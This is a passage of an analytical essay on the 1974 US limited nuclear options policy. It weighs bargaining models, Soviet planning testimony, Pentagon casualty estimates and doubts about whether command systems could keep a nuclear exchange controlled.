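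He found that states in the model prefer smaller, less destructive options. This makes sense if destruction invites retaliation, because a state that can apply some pressure with a small attack then has no reason to launch a large one. A small attack also leaves more targets to threaten later.

Powell also found that states want counterforce options even when these cannot limit the total damage an opponent could do. This is surprising because the usual argument for attacking enemy missiles is that fewer would be left to hit you. American attacks could no longer limit the damage in this way, but Powell's result suggests that attacks on weapons might still be useful in a bargaining exchange, where neither side has fired all its weapons. It doesn't follow that they would be useful in the all-out attacks planned in the SIOP.

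Smaller options may also make a nuclear exchange more likely, which was the most awkward result for supporters of limited options. Both states would rather use small attacks than large ones, but a small attack is easier to begin, and it may persuade the opponent less because the attacker risks less. A state might then need several small attacks to show as much resolve as one large attack would have.

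The economist Martin Shubik studied a similar trap in 1971 with his dollar auction, a game in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. A first bid of a few cents looks like a bargain. But once two people have bid 90 cents and a dollar, the lower bidder can stop and lose 90 cents, or bid $1.10 and lose only 10 cents if the other person gives up. A nuclear exchange could likewise begin with an attack that seems to risk little, then draw both sides into a contest that neither would have entered had it foreseen the final losses.

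Powell's last result was that uncertainty may significantly strengthen deterrence. In the invented example, a target that knew it was facing an irresolute state would do as it pleased. If it suspects that the state might be resolute, it has some reason for caution, so irresolute states benefit from being hard to tell apart from resolute ones. Uncertainty also makes the strikes possible, because a target that knew its opponent was resolute would stop at once and no strike would be needed.

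Powell's results come from a simplified model, and he claimed only that smaller options "may" make an exchange more likely. The model shows that the critics' worry is consistent with rational behaviour on both sides, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an exchange would have been in Germany in 1974.

### Options that are too mild

Kissinger wanted limited nuclear options, but according to a 1974 Pentagon memo, he called many of the Pentagon's too timid. He thought nuclear use must have "a decisive military effect" to convince an enemy to stop, and that too mild an option would probably persuade the enemy to persevere, reply tit for tat, or both. *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes this as an early doubt that Kissinger overcame before he put the case for flexibility to Nixon, but its references suggest the doubt came later. The memo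 is document 36 in the State Department's volume, while Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon is document 30 and NSDM-242 is document 31. If the volume runs in date order, Kissinger had already won the argument for limited options when he criticized the ones the Pentagon produced.

The example shows why the complaint makes sense. A mild option that carries little risk would attract irresolute states, so the target would learn little from it. The target might even conclude that a resolute state would have done something bigger. If resolute states chose the mild option 30 percent of the time and irresolute ones 60 percent of the time, a mild strike would lower the target's estimate of the chance that the striker is resolute from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

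But with this remedy, Kissinger confuses two ways of ending a war, denial and coercion. A militarily decisive strike might stop an advancing army by destroying it. This is denial, and it can work whatever the enemy believes about American resolve. A coercive strike has to involve sacrifice or danger for the side that orders it, and the amount of destruction is only a rough guide to that. One warhead on an empty training ground inside the Soviet Union would have almost no military effect, yet it could expose the United States to retaliation on its own soil. Fifty warheads on Soviet forces in a remote country might do far more military damage at less risk to Americans.

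A bigger strike also makes the other steps harder because it gives Soviet leaders more reason to retaliate and leaves them with less to lose. It may also persuade them that Washington has already decided on a general war. Powell's finding that states prefer smaller options is a reason to doubt that more destruction is always better, but it doesn't justify an option so small that anyone would order it. Kissinger was right that an option can be too mild, but he was wrong to measure mildness mainly by military effect. The planners needed strikes that were dangerous to order but still clearly limited, and it is hard to think of many.

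### What stands behind the threat

Gray went further at the 1977 meeting, saying that limited options probably could not pressure the Soviet Union into returning to its starting lines, given the likely balance of nuclear forces. If the United States was serious about them, he said, it had to back them with "a major war-waging capability". Otherwise, according to Wellnitz, he thought the United States would be "licensing a Soviet response" that it had not really anticipated.

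Kilgour and Zagare's later model is a good way to test this claim, although they built it to study conflicts in general. The model has two players, Challenger and Defender, and two levels of conflict, limited and all-out. Challenger can leave things as they are or start a dispute. If it starts one, Defender can concede, respond at the limited level, or escalate. After a limited response, Challenger can accept a limited conflict or escalate. If Challenger escalates, Defender must back down or join an all-out conflict. Both players recognise the line between the two levels and know when someone has crossed it.

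In one numerical example, a Defender that would fight a limited war but not a general one faces a Challenger that would fight a general war rather than back down. Defender values limited conflict at 60, conceding at once at 50, backing down after Challenger has escalated at 20, and general war at 0. If Defender fights a limited war, Challenger can settle for 40 or escalate and get 45, because it knows that Defender will then back down. Defender can foresee that fighting would leave it with 20, so it concedes immediately for 50 and gains nothing from its willingness to fight a limited war.

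Suppose that Defender values general war at 30 instead of 0. War is still terrible for Defender, but better than the 20 it would get by backing down late. Challenger would then get only 25 from escalating, so it would accept the limited conflict, which is worth 40. But leaving things alone is worth 60 to Challenger, so it doesn't start the dispute.

This supports Gray's main point that a limited option is of little use if the opponent can escalate and be confident that the United States will then give up. It also explains why even a costly strike can fail when the target starts with a low estimate of American resolve.

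Gray developed the point into a demand for what he called a theory of victory. His 1979 article, *Nuclear strategy*, warns that if deterrence failed, a president could only surrender or go on without a clear strategy. Becker (2020), in *Strategy in the New Era of Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, explains that Gray thought constant talk of mutual suicide encouraged enemies to doubt American threats. Gray wanted Soviet leaders to understand that the United States had a clear and attainable way to come out on top. In 1980, he and Keith Payne wrote that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet Union at a cost that would allow American recovery, a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What’s the Objective in a Nuclear War?*

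A year later Gray (1981), in *Nuclear Strategy and National Style*, recommended giving as much attention to protecting the American homeland as to destroying Soviet assets. This bears fairly directly on limited strikes, because a president who expected most Americans to survive a general war could more believably threaten to risk one. Gray also thought the United States should threaten what Soviet leaders most feared losing, which he judged to be the essential assets of the Soviet state rather than the lives of its citizens. He doubted that those leaders would treat nuclear war as bargaining.

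The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that the problem was "victory's impracticality", not the lack of a theory of victory. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Gray, because a theory of victory would not remove the Soviet Union's ability to strike back. Jervis agreed with Gray that mixed messages weakened deterrence, and recommended strong forces and an unambiguous commitment. Becker finds it hard to see how a government could show that much resolve without a strategy designed to win.

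In the model, Defender only has to prefer fighting a general war to backing down when it has to choose, and Challenger has to believe this. Defender does not have to win the war or expect to, which suggests an answer to Becker. A state might prefer to fight because it expected to win, or because it cared enormously about what it would otherwise lose. Gray was right to ask what would follow the limited strike, but he asked for more than the threat logically requires.

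His remedy could also weaken the assurance. Soviet leaders would see little difference between forces capable of winning a nuclear war and forces meant to start one. If they expected Washington to use those forces anyway, stopping the war in Germany would not make the Soviet Union safer.

### Whether small options make nuclear war more likely

The most common criticism of the new policy in 1974 was that it would make nuclear weapons easier to use. In *Foreign Policy*, Herbert Scoville called it "Flexible MADness", a play on the initials of mutual assured destruction. A president who would never order a strike with 2,500 warheads might order one with five. He might also feel he had to, because his opponent knew the plan existed and would draw conclusions if he didn't use it.

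Powell's model supports, as a possibility, the charge that limited options make nuclear use more likely, and supporters of those options should probably have conceded it. Their better reply was that the risk of general war also matters. Suppose that a president with only large options would use them in 2 percent of grave crises, while a president who also had small options would use those in 10 percent and would never open with a large attack. Nuclear use would be five times as likely with the small options. But if one limited strike in ten led to general war, the chance of general war would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. If half of them did, it would rise to 5 percent. The two policies would carry the same risk of general war if one limited strike in five led to it. This comparison leaves out the deaths from the limited strikes themselves.

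Defenders also argued that the policy would lead to fewer crises. Kissinger told Nixon that the old strategy's loss of credibility "detracts from our overall deterrent", and he expected the allies to see in time that limited options tied American nuclear forces more closely to their defence. Schlesinger added, in a passage that the Air & Space Forces Association reprints, that the Soviet Union should not have a wider range of options than the United States. Soviet leaders could keep the option of small strikes even if the United States gave it up.

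Kilgour and Zagare's results partly support this argument. When Challenger knows that Defender would fight at both levels, it leaves the status quo alone. When Challenger knows that Defender would never respond at the low level, as under a policy of massive retaliation, limited conflict cannot occur in equilibrium. This is weak support for the critics, because Defender usually concedes instead, and sometimes the two sides end up in an all-out conflict.

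Limited conflict is most likely when Challenger is unsure whether Defender would respond at the low level. In these cases, Challenger usually starts a dispute and usually gets what it wants. Occasionally it has misjudged Defender and is surprised by a limited response. It then stops, because it now thinks Defender would also match any escalation. Kilgour and Zagare give the Cuban missile crisis and the Korean crisis of 1950 as examples. This effect is fairly close to what Schlesinger hoped a limited nuclear strike would achieve, although none of their examples involved one.

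The model gives less reason for confidence about what happens after the first response. In its numerical example, eight of the fourteen main equilibria allow limited conflict, but only one rules out escalation beyond it. Between two and six equilibria are possible for any given set of beliefs, so even a government that knew exactly what its enemy believed could not be sure how the confrontation would develop.

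American policy after 1974 created much the same uncertainty that makes limited conflict likely. The United States had announced that it wanted limited options but had been slow to prepare them. Soviet leaders could have believed that an American president might use a small option without being confident that he would. If defenders of limited options were right that well-known and well-backed options would prevent war, then announcing them without fully preparing them was probably the most dangerous policy.

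In 1974 nobody could estimate from experience how often a limited strike would lead to general war, because no two nuclear powers had ever tried to bargain this way.

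## Whether the opponent would see the strike as limited

In NSDM-242, Nixon told planners to limit strikes in ways that the United States could "clearly and credibly" communicate to the enemy. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon reprints the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Limited Nuclear Options* (2010), along with the strategist Bernard Brodie's 1959 remark that "it takes two to keep a war limited". Soviet leaders would interpret an attack for themselves, even though a president could choose the number of weapons and their targets.

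### What the other side could see

Suppose American aircraft drop five nuclear bombs on five airfields in Poland. The president has limited the strike in several ways. He has used only five bombs, sent them only by aircraft based in Europe, hit only airfields, stayed out of the Soviet Union and spared Warsaw. Soviet leaders would see five explosions and would have to work out which of these limits he intended to keep and which were incidental. If a sixth bomb destroyed a railway bridge in Poland the next day, the president might think he had kept to his limit on territory, while Soviet leaders might think he had broken a limit on targets.

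Some limits also take longer to recognise than others. Soviet leaders could locate the explosions almost at once, but they would have to wait to learn that the attack had stopped at five bombs. They would find it hardest to tell which targets the attacker meant to spare, because a city it is deliberately sparing looks the same as one it plans to hit later.

Missiles would leave little time to wait and see whether a strike was limited. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, draws on interviews with retired Soviet officers and officials and on lectures given at the Soviet General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975. The lecturers expected the warning system to alert the high command within three or four minutes, so that leaders could decide on a reply before American warheads landed. By the mid-1970s, Soviet missiles could leave their silos about a minute after the order.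 Soviet leaders might therefore have had to judge the size of an American attack while the missiles were still in flight. Radar might have distinguished five missiles from five hundred, but it could not have shown whether more would follow.

The Soviet General Staff also tended to expect the worst. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos had relatively little protection and were close to one another and to their control centre. Soviet planners concluded that the United States had not built these missiles to survive an attack and must mean to fire them first. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all the Soviet officials interviewed for a Pentagon study directed by Hines believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. People who believed this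 could easily have mistaken a few missiles for the start of a general attack.

### Why "none" is a clearer limit than "a few"

Some strategists argued that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just a more powerful form of artillery, so using one need not change a war much. Schelling thought this confused a weapon's effects with how enemies agree on limits. A limit holds because both sides recognise it and each expects the other to observe it, even when the physical difference between what it allows and what it forbids is trivial.

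Schelling's example was the border between the Soviet Union and Iran. The land is much the same a hundred miles north of the border as a hundred miles south, but an army that crossed the border would have no other obvious place to stop. If Soviet leaders let a small incursion pass, they would be conceding that their territory was open to a gradually expanding war. He made a similar point about the French war in Indochina, to which the United States sent equipment but no troops. Governments treated equipment and soldiers differently, even though an economist could argue that they are interchangeable resources.

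Schelling argues that nuclear weapons are different mainly because of a strong tradition that they are different. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he compares this tradition with the limit on poison gas. Governments could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer or more sensible than a complete ban. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the easiest guess.

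A rule allowing a few nuclear weapons has the same problem. If ten are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not, and if airfields are acceptable targets, bridges may be too. Schelling thought technical progress made this worse, because engineers had produced weapons of every size and many ways to deliver them, leaving no natural break between one limited use and the next.

American planners had set their own limits, but the Soviets would have found some of them almost impossible to recognise. Schlesinger's secret guidance, for example, protected cities through rules about population and housing floor space, which the Soviets could not have worked out from where the weapons landed.

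After the first nuclear explosion, both governments could still recognise a few simple limits, such as a rule against strikes on Soviet or American soil or a rule against attacking cities. These are serious candidates for a stopping point between using no nuclear weapons and using all of them. But as Schelling pointed out, breaking one limit weakens the others, because it shows that neither side can take limits for granted. A president who ordered a limited strike would be asking his enemy to trust a less clear limit while breaking the clearest one, the rule against using nuclear weapons at all.

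### How many people a "limited" attack would kill

Sparing cities is a useful signal only if most of the people in them survive. In March 1974, Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on American military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey asked how the Pentagon had reached this figure. In September, Schlesinger returned with computer calculations estimating that an attack on all 1,054 American intercontinental missile silos would kill about 800,000 people if the population had extensive shelters and used them.

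The senators asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to check the casualty figures. Its panel of experts replied in February 1975 that the estimates were "substantially too low". The panel also noted that the hypothetical attack did not seem designed to destroy as many missiles as possible, and asked how much military damage it would do. This mattered because a planner can produce a low casualty estimate by assuming an attack too ineffective for an enemy to choose.

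One member of the panel, the physicist Sidney Drell, later described the dispute with Frank von Hippel. Drell and von Hippel (1976), in *Limited Nuclear War*, give the Pentagon's original estimate and its revised ones of July 1975:

| Date of estimate | Soviet attack | Deaths | Military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each silo | About 800,000 | Not estimated |
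| July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million | 42% of silos destroyed |
| July 1975 | Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, plus 46 bomber bases and two missile-submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% of land-based missiles, 60% of bombers on the ground and 90% of missile submarines in port destroyed |
| July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million | 80% of silos destroyed |

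The higher figures come partly from heavier attacks. But the first two attacks in the table use almost the same explosive power against each silo, and the second estimate is seven times the first. Most of that difference must come from the other assumptions.

An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which falls back as radioactive dust. The Pentagon found that surface bursts could cause four times as many deaths from fallout as air bursts, while destroying about as many missiles. Surface bursts also don't have to be placed as precisely, so an attacker had some reason to choose them. In one of the Pentagon's calculations, typical March winds produced three times as many casualties as typical June winds, because they carried the fallout over different towns.

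The assumptions about shelter were especially optimistic. The Pentagon assumed about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Halving the assumed protection from shelters increased estimated deaths by more than half. Drell and von Hippel thought the United States would need a much larger civil defence programme, with rehearsals and plans to evacuate cities, to come close to this level of sheltering.

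A civil defence programme would also send a signal. At a hearing in April 1976, published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Senator William Proxmire asked whether Soviet civil defence showed a willingness to fight a nuclear war or a fear that American strength made one unavoidable. The two motives were hard to tell apart. Soviet leaders who saw Americans leaving their cities before a small nuclear strike would have had to answer the same question about the United States in much less time.

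Drell and von Hippel assumed that an attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, one of nine missile bases, would use two 1-megaton surface bursts on each silo. In a wind of 20 miles per hour, fallout that could kill half the people sheltering in ordinary houses would reach the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles per hour, it would reach Virginia.

The argument continued after the Pentagon revised its figures. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) covers a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces as one of its cases and cites a newer study that put the deaths at 8 to 12 million without warning, or 5 to 8 million with it. Many bomber and submarine bases were close to cities. According to the report, an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects alone.

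Given these figures, a government could not expect the other side to regard an attack on a thousand missile silos as limited. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, a later study in Scientific American, concludes much the same, that the victims would find it difficult to distinguish such an attack from a deliberate attack on the population. The calculations were for attacks on the United States, but Drell and von Hippel presumed that a map of the Soviet Union would look similar.

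They weaken the case for striking five airfields much less. Drell and von Hippel objected that attacks causing few casualties would be militarily insignificant, which is a strong objection if the strike is meant to disarm the enemy but a weak one if it is meant to change the enemy's mind. They suggested that a president who wanted a small response could target an air base, a naval base or a supply depot. Schlesinger had weakened his case by defending the small strike and the large one together.

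The harm from even a small strike would be hard for its victims to measure, because fallout goes on harming people after the bombing stops. If fallout lands ten hours after an explosion, 40 percent of the radiation dose is still to come after four days, and 25 percent after 40 days. Some of the worst symptoms of radiation sickness begin two or three weeks after exposure. If the attacker had used surface bursts, Soviet leaders would have had to choose their reply without knowing how many people the strike had killed, and the death toll would have kept rising while the attacker claimed to be showing restraint.

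The two governments also estimated the effects of nuclear weapons differently. According to Hines, Soviet scientists concluded from animal tests and older German data that a blast pressure of 7 pounds per square inch was enough to kill people, while American scientists put the average lethal level at 40. A Soviet officer would therefore have expected many more deaths from the same blast than an American officer would.

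### What Soviet officials said and what they planned

Soviet officials said publicly that they would answer any nuclear attack with a massive one, and many American analysts concluded that limited strikes would fail. Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, argued that American ideas about limited nuclear war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not show the restraint Washington expected. But he warned that the evidence was ambiguous, that the beliefs could slowly change, and that the pressures of a crisis might matter as much as doctrine.

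The later interviews suggest that the public position was partly a bluff. Vitalii Kataev, who spent 18 years in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, confirmed that Soviet officials had threatened a massive reply mainly to strengthen deterrence. If the United States had launched a limited strike, the leaders would have met to decide what to do.

The General Staff had meanwhile begun to study smaller replies. Until 1976, its main scenario for a major war began with a massive nuclear exchange, followed by fighting on land. It then gradually introduced a scenario that began with conventional fighting and moved to limited nuclear strikes, full-scale nuclear exchanges and a concluding period. From 1978, officers debated whether to match a limited American strike or exceed it. If the United States made 20 strikes, the Soviet Union might answer with 15 or 30, but the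 planners preferred an equal number against similar targets, such as troops, airfields, control centres and missile fields.

By then the Soviet Union had the equipment to do this. General Makhmut Gareev, in charge of training in the General Staff, told Hines that in the early 1970s the Soviets replaced an "all or nothing" command system, designed only for massive strikes, with one that could launch missiles from individual sites. Before that change, Soviet leaders might have recognised an American strike as limited and still had no good way to answer it in kind with their long-range missiles. RAND's *Selective Nuclear Operations and Soviet Strategy* had described some of this from the outside, noting that Soviet leaders publicly rejected controlled nuclear war while acquiring forces capable of more measured use.

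None of this amounts to a Soviet version of NSDM-242. The discussion of limited strikes seems to have stayed inside the General Staff. A former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles, denied that his service had planned or practised them. Kataev had attended high-level meetings on the subject and insisted that the political and military leaders there never accepted selective use of nuclear weapons, even battlefield ones. Even the planners expected a limited exchange to last several days at most.

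Most of the detail about the General Staff's planning comes from one man, General Andrian Danilevich, who was recalling events from more than a decade earlier. Burr and Savranskaya note that memories can fade and that people choose what to recall. Still, his account is believable partly because he admitted that the officers closest to the planning had no idea whether it would work.

Hines pressed Kataev on this in June 1993. He described three American missiles hitting military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East with little damage to anything else, and asked whether Brezhnev and his closest colleagues would really have launched everything. Kataev stood up, struggled for some time and answered, "I just don't know."

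His uncertainty is probably the most useful piece of evidence about the Soviet response. If a man who had worked with the Soviet leaders for years could not predict their decision, planners in Washington had little chance of doing so. Soviet officials had also made prediction harder by trying to convince Americans that the reply would be automatic.

Soviet leaders did not believe that a war could stay limited. Schlesinger told Hines that if they expected any limited American strike to lead to general war, the prospect of such a strike would deter them all the more. This is a fair argument about preventing a war, but once the president had ordered the strike, the same belief would give Soviet leaders a reason to launch their own weapons before they lost them.

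### Why Moscow might have held back anyway

*How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine* (Lambeth, 1978) argued that Soviet doctrine helped military planners organise their ideas but did not bind the politicians, who were conservative men and would feel a strong pull towards caution in a major confrontation. *Risk and Uncertainty in Soviet Deliberations About War* (Lambeth, 1981) used past Soviet behaviour in crises, among other evidence, to suggest that the more ominous parts of the doctrine were somewhat less alarming than they looked.

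The interviews give this argument some support. Burr and Savranskaya describe a 1972 command exercise at which officers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of Soviet industry. One general recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button as part of the exercise, and checked with his defence minister that it was not real. A man this frightened of nuclear war might have looked hard for a reason to believe that an American strike was limited, but he might also have panicked or left the decision to his generals.

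Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued at the 1976 hearing that the Soviet leaders' own theory of war favoured restraint. He described them as careful students of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a means to political ends, and said they would never forget that violence could grow until it defeated its purpose. Nitze could imagine them fighting a controlled nuclear war against important military targets while sparing cities and industry, if they thought war was unavoidable. He could not believe they would consider a war in which each side hit industrial targets and avoided military ones. The General Staff's later preference for military targets suggests he was right about this.

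On the other side, Warner (1989), in *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, found that Soviet forces could operate under a wide range of self-imposed limits and that Moscow kept tight control over the first release of nuclear weapons. But he also found a strong preference for striking first, for potentially decisive effect, once nuclear war in Europe seemed close. These findings are compatible, since a government that wants to limit a war can still believe it has to act before the enemy does.

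Benjamin Lambeth suggested in RAND's *Selective Nuclear Options in American and Soviet Strategic Policy* (1976) that Washington need not settle this question, because flexibility is valuable whatever the Soviet Union does. This is right about having the options, since more choices don't leave a president any worse informed. The argument is less convincing when an option is used to send a message, because the result then depends almost entirely on the people receiving it.

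### How much the two sides would have to share

A limit could have held even if Soviet leaders did not accept the American theory of bargaining, as long as each government noticed the same line, believed the other had noticed it too, and preferred stopping there to risking something worse. The Soviet border meets the first condition fairly well, but a rule about the number of warheads or the floor space of damaged houses would need a good deal of prior explanation.

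Each side would also have to believe that the other was not trying to disarm it. Schelling argued that a limited strike would be harder to mistake for the start of a general war if both sides' nuclear forces could survive an attack, because starting a general war would then be suicide. In 1974 both sides' weapons broadly met this condition, since neither side could find all the other's submarines. But Soviet officers doubted that their command system would survive, and about three-quarters of the Soviet deterrent was in land-based missiles. The accurate American missiles that Schlesinger wanted would have made those officers more anxious, and so less likely to recognise a small strike as limited.

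Prior arrangements could have helped the opponent see that a strike was limited. Schelling observed that two countries trying to stop a false alarm from turning into a war would have no time to search for signs of cheating. Each side would have to show the other what it was doing, perhaps by flying its bombers in plain view of the other's radar. He suggested building inspection systems larger than peacetime agreements required, so that they would be ready in an emergency. A president ordering a limited strike would have had the harder task of showing that nothing else was on its way. The 1974 policy would have made this even harder, because commanders would normally put the rest of the nuclear force on alert at the same time.

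Two governments that both wanted a small war could still have disagreed about its limits. Danilevich described one Soviet reply that would have sent six missiles to Europe and two to the continental United States, so that no selective exchange would leave Americans untouched. A Soviet planner could reasonably call this proportionate, because a nuclear war in Europe would threaten Soviet territory from the start. But if a president had bombed only Polish airfields to keep both homelands out of the war, he would have concluded from the two missiles heading for the United States that Moscow had rejected that limit.

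## Whether a nuclear exchange could be stopped

A limited strike is meant to create a pause in which the enemy reconsiders. During that pause, both governments would have to find out what the explosions had destroyed, work out what the other side meant, give orders to their own forces, get messages to each other and agree to stop. They would have to do this while the war was damaging the equipment they needed.

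The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, doubted that leaders in a nuclear war could see the whole situation or act exactly as they intended. He thought some strategists imagined such a war as a game of chess, in which players can do both.

### What both governments must do between strikes

A president would learn about an attack on the United States mainly from the satellites and radars that detected it. Ashton Carter, who became secretary of defense thirty years later, thought their data might be the only clear indication the president got of the attack's scale. In a war of several rounds, the sensors have to survive the first attack to measure the second, whereas in a single exchange they only have to last until the first warheads land.

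Sensors can also be wrong when nobody has attacked them. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at the air defence headquarters in Colorado produced false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The incident was harmless because the signals changed erratically and the world was calm. Officers would have found a false warning much easier to believe the day after a nuclear strike on Poland.

Leaders would have to infer the attacker's intentions from the pattern of explosions, although some of the pattern would be accidental. Suppose a president ordered ten warheads fired from submarines at the same moment, but one submarine missed the broadcast and fired its two warheads six hours late. Soviet leaders would see a strike, a pause and then a second strike. They might reasonably conclude that the president had considered stopping and decided against it.

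Submarines are particularly hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. The large transmitters on shore would have been easy to destroy, so the Navy relied on aircraft that trailed antennas several miles long. The submarine had to trail its own antenna within a few metres of the surface, which limited its depth and speed. This system was good enough for sending a short coded order to fire, but much less suitable for arranging a series of small, carefully timed attacks.

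An order to cease fire has to reach every unit that already has permission to shoot, while an order to retaliate only has to reach enough of the force. A single submarine or artillery battery that misses the ceasefire order could restart the war.

The two governments could communicate over the hot line, a teletype link between their capitals. Ashton Carter pointed out that all its terminals were in prime target areas. Officials were adding facsimile machines so that leaders could exchange maps, but they had repeatedly rejected voice and video links because they feared that leaders talking directly in a crisis might misunderstand each other. If the two governments had arranged it beforehand, they could have replaced the hot line with ordinary high-frequency radio once the upper atmosphere had recovered from the explosions.

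To stop a nuclear exchange, someone on each side has to have the authority to end the war, and one side has to accept that the other fired last. After American military leaders suggested that they might attack the Soviet leadership, Ashton Carter asked who would then be available to help stop the fighting.

He illustrated the overall problem with numbers he admitted were arbitrary. He listed eight steps between the Soviet order for a limited attack on the United States and a later Soviet order to stand down, and gave each a 90 percent chance of going as planned. The chance that all eight would go as planned was 43 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each step would have to work almost 99 percent of the time. If a second round of eight equally reliable steps were needed, the chance that all sixteen would go as planned would fall to about 19 percent.

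The other 57 percent isn't the chance of a general war. If the American order to retaliate never reached the forces, for example, the fighting might end sooner. But the calculation shows how quickly a plan becomes unreliable as steps are added, even when each step is fairly reliable.

### The White House assessment of 1977

American officials privately identified much of this problem by 1977. President Carter asked how the United States would conduct a limited nuclear war and whether its command system would survive one. After the Pentagon answered, Brzezinski told Carter that the procedure for a limited operation was "not very realistic", especially since the Soviets had said they preferred to attack command and control at the start of a conflict. The order to retaliate might be very secure, but the Pentagon had not addressed whether the country's leaders could survive to run a war for days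 or weeks.

In summary, he said the United States had a doctrine and a targeting capability for limited nuclear war but seemed to lack "some of the defensive capabilities that would make it practical".

The Pentagon's own papers raised doubts about whether a nuclear exchange could be controlled. One said that even a limited exchange could severely damage the command system if the enemy aimed at it. President Carter underlined the words about aiming at command and control and wrote "certain target" beside them. Another paper listed the ability to control escalation as the basic political assumption behind the limited options. The main report said that nobody had yet found an acceptable way for the president, diplomats and commanders to work together during an exchange. It called the question of how far limited strikes could influence Soviet behaviour "perhaps unanswerable".

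The Pentagon raised these doubts even though it was recommending that President Carter keep the policy. It argued that the stakes were high enough to justify trying to control escalation even if the effort would probably fail, as long as nobody had a clearly better approach. It also expected communications with commanders overseas to get worse during a limited war but remain adequate. The gap therefore mattered less for a strike of a few bombs on Polish airfields than for an exchange in which the Soviet Union attacked Washington.

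### Ball on the command system

In 1981 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball publicly made the technical case against controlled nuclear war in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* The Reagan administration had just announced an $18 billion programme to strengthen the command system, partly so that the United States could fight a graduated nuclear war. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*, Ball thought the command system was inherently vulnerable, however much it was hardened.

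In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, LIN (1983), a subscriber to an arms-control mailing list, summarized Ball's argument. Massive retaliation demands little of a command system because only a small number of weapons must survive and receive an order. Most of the equipment is therefore backup. A controlled war requires precise attacks on particular targets at particular times, with fresh information arriving throughout, so nearly all the equipment has to work and very little is left as backup. By this account, the Soviet Union could have used 2 percent of its warheads to make a coordinated, measured American response impossible.

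Ball found weaknesses almost everywhere. Fixed command posts were at least as vulnerable as missile silos. Satellites depended on a few unprotected ground stations, and burning natural gas had temporarily blinded two satellites in 1975. Airborne command posts were much harder to hit, but they could operate for only about three days before the crews were exhausted and the engines ran low on oil. By then, their airfields would probably have been destroyed.

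Other specialists had similar worries. In *Strategic Command and Control* (Brookings, 1985), Bruce Blair complained that analysts had concentrated on whether weapons would survive and paid too little attention to the system that would direct them. Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* reports that the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the system would still assure devastating retaliation, although that retaliation might be less coherent. This assessment is largely compatible with Ball's view, because he never claimed that the United States would be unable to retaliate.

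Ball thought control was untenable "beyond the detonation of several tens of nuclear weapons", but he didn't claim that a few explosions would destroy the command system. *Des Ball*, an obituary essay by Kampmark, quotes him as allowing that carefully conducted attacks to demonstrate resolve might have a "salutary effect". Five bombs on Polish airfields would be well below several tens, so his argument is much stronger against a long exchange than against a single small strike.

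But if a small strike fails, Ball's objection soon applies again. If the United States used five weapons, the Soviet Union replied with five, each side then used ten, and the United States followed with twenty, the fifth strike would bring the total to fifty explosions.

### Whether fear would help leaders to stop

The defenders' best reply is that leaders would have overwhelming reasons to stop. A 1972 American analysis estimated that the largest possible exchange would kill 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens if the Soviet Union struck first. In August 1973 Kissinger told colleagues that he did not believe Soviet leaders had an unlimited urge to escalate, and that they would be "looking for excuses not to".

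Ball argued that leaders who could not be sure of controlling a nuclear war would probably never start one, however limited their options. In *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?*, Matthew Costlow (2023) challenges this by asking why the same fear would stop restraining them once a few weapons had exploded. If anything, the fear should grow, because the danger would be more real. The strategist Herman Kahn made the same prediction in 1965, writing that both sides would probably be frightened enough to accept a compromise almost immediately.

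I think Costlow has found a real gap in the critics' argument, but only part of it is open.

Frightened people choose whatever looks safest. In peacetime, that is usually to do nothing. Once nuclear strikes have begun, a government that waits may lose its headquarters and its ability to give orders, so the same fear may lead it to fire. Costlow accepts that the survival instinct can favor either restraint or attack. The leaders in a limited nuclear war would also be a selected group, made up of those whom fear had already failed to stop.

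Costlow also assumes throughout that leaders keep control of their forces. This is reasonable in a study of what leaders would want, but it leaves out much of what Ball disputed. Two governments could both desperately want to stop and still be unable to. Blair expected the United States and the Soviet Union to lose control of their arsenals quickly in a nuclear war, which would make their willingness to bargain largely irrelevant.

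### The incentive to attack headquarters early

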